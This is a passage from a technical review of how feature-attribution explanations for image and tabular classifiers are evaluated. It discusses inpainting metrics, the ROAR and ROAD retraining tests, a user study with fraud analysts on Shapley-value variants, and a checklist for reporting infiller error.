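| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

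Inpainting performs best for the three convolutional networks, but blurring does slightly better for ViT. Step 4 probably contributes to the separation. If the random map changes for the new image, only about 19% of its top pixels would count at the 10% level, so the random score falls even when the prediction changes as intended. An explanation that always marked the centre of the image would get a perfect consistency score.

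The rankings differ too. For all three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranks first on the older tests, while GradCAM or FullGrad does best on the inpainting metric. The paper suggests that altering SmoothGrad's scattered pixels, as the older tests do, disrupts the classifier. That is plausible, but reducing every map to patches also puts scattered maps at a disadvantage.

In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses, choosing which of two maps better matched the image and the prediction. The study used images on which the inpainting metric and an older test ranked different maps higher. Participants overwhelmingly preferred the map the inpainting metric ranked higher, and they agreed strongly with one another (Fleiss' kappa of 0.79). The paper presents this as evidence of faithfulness as well as plausibility, but the participants couldn't see what the classifier had used to make its predictions.

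### Retraining the model after removal

A model's output can change because evidence is missing or because the altered image looks strange. Remove and retrain (ROAR) is meant to rule out the second cause by removing the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from every image, then training a new classifier on the altered images. Pham and colleagues did the same with words. In the original ROAR experiments, accuracy fell no more for many popular explanation methods than when pixels were removed at random.

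*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this to negative scores. Suppose 60% of the photographs that show pointed ears are of wolves and 40% are of huskies, so the classifier treats ears as evidence for wolves and against huskies. ROAR removes the ears from the wolf photographs, where they score highly, but leaves them in the husky photographs, where their score is negative. The only pointed ears left belong to huskies, so the new classifier can use them to recognise huskies.

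Their main remedy is to keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest, so higher accuracy indicates a better explanation. They also briefly fine-tune the classifier's last layer instead of retraining the whole model, which is about 100 times as fast. This keeps the test closer to the original model, because a fully retrained model can learn from features that the original ignored.

On three small image datasets with 90% of the pixels removed, all three gradient methods did worse than random under ROAR. When the test kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients always did best. Cai and colleagues expected this from theory and see it as confirmation. However, the test filled removed pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, so the result is partly circular.

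They defend this match, arguing that a different filler can bias the test and that generative models give less control over what changes. Their argument makes sense for checking whether a method correctly calculates the quantity it defines. A matched test can't show that one removal rule is better than another, but it can still reveal a failure. For a Swin transformer on ImageNet, integrated gradients did no better than random even with the matching baseline.

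A retrained classifier can also learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this strongly affects the results. Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), reduces the effect without retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%.

An inpainter might hide the hole's outline, but it could restore class information from the surroundings or leave traces that a new classifier learns to use. At 3 seconds per image, Stable Diffusion would also need about 44 days on one machine to fill ImageNet's 1.28 million training images once.

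### How explanations affected analysts' decisions

None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps anyone make a better decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* describes an experiment with eight variants of Shapley values and 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud.

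Participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. The table gives odds ratios for five of the eight variants. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each variant with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

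| Removal rule | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

Conditional explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. If participants felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. If they were right in 80% of cases, an odds ratio of 0.99 would leave accuracy almost unchanged. The paper warns that explanations could therefore lead people to rely too much on the model.

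The accuracy estimate is imprecise, though. Its standard error of 0.19 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44, so accuracy could have fallen from 80% to 73% or risen to 85%. A fixed baseline at the mean had almost the same effect on confidence, so the increase isn't specific to conditional removal.

Better deletion and insertion results didn't predict greater clarity or confidence. Of the eight variants, the zero baseline had the best deletion result but the lowest clarity rating.

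The experiment doesn't show how generative infilling would perform, because the researchers excluded generative methods as too slow for production systems. Its conditional variant instead gave more weight to similar rows from a background sample of 100, which may contain few close matches when the data has up to 54 features. The neural network that produced the explanations was also less accurate for this variant. Its top feature matched the reference calculation 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal removal. Analysts might respond differently to better conditional estimates.

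### What to report with the scores

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting explanations. The checklist includes the model output, the definition of a feature, the value function, the number of samples and at least one test each of faithfulness and stability. The paper notes that a generative infiller needs its own validation, but the checklist doesn't specifically list the infiller's error.

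The table shows the minimum for an explanation that uses an infiller or surrogate, with example entries for the census income model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The question the numbers answer | What does each feature's value tell us about this person's predicted income, given how features vary together? |
| The removal rule and list of features | Conditional removal, with all 14 features, including sex |
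| The infiller or surrogate and its training data | VAEAC, trained on the model's training records |
| Its error | MSE_v of 0.027 on held-out records, compared with 0.041 for marginal removal |
| The number of samples | 250 draws per coalition, with the number of coalitions and the random seed |

MSE_v suits tabular data. For images, the error entry could give the share of inspected fills in which the object reappeared or something new appeared. For text, it could give how often the language model restored the original word. If the report includes a deletion or insertion test, it should also name the filler used in the test and give the result with at least one other filler.
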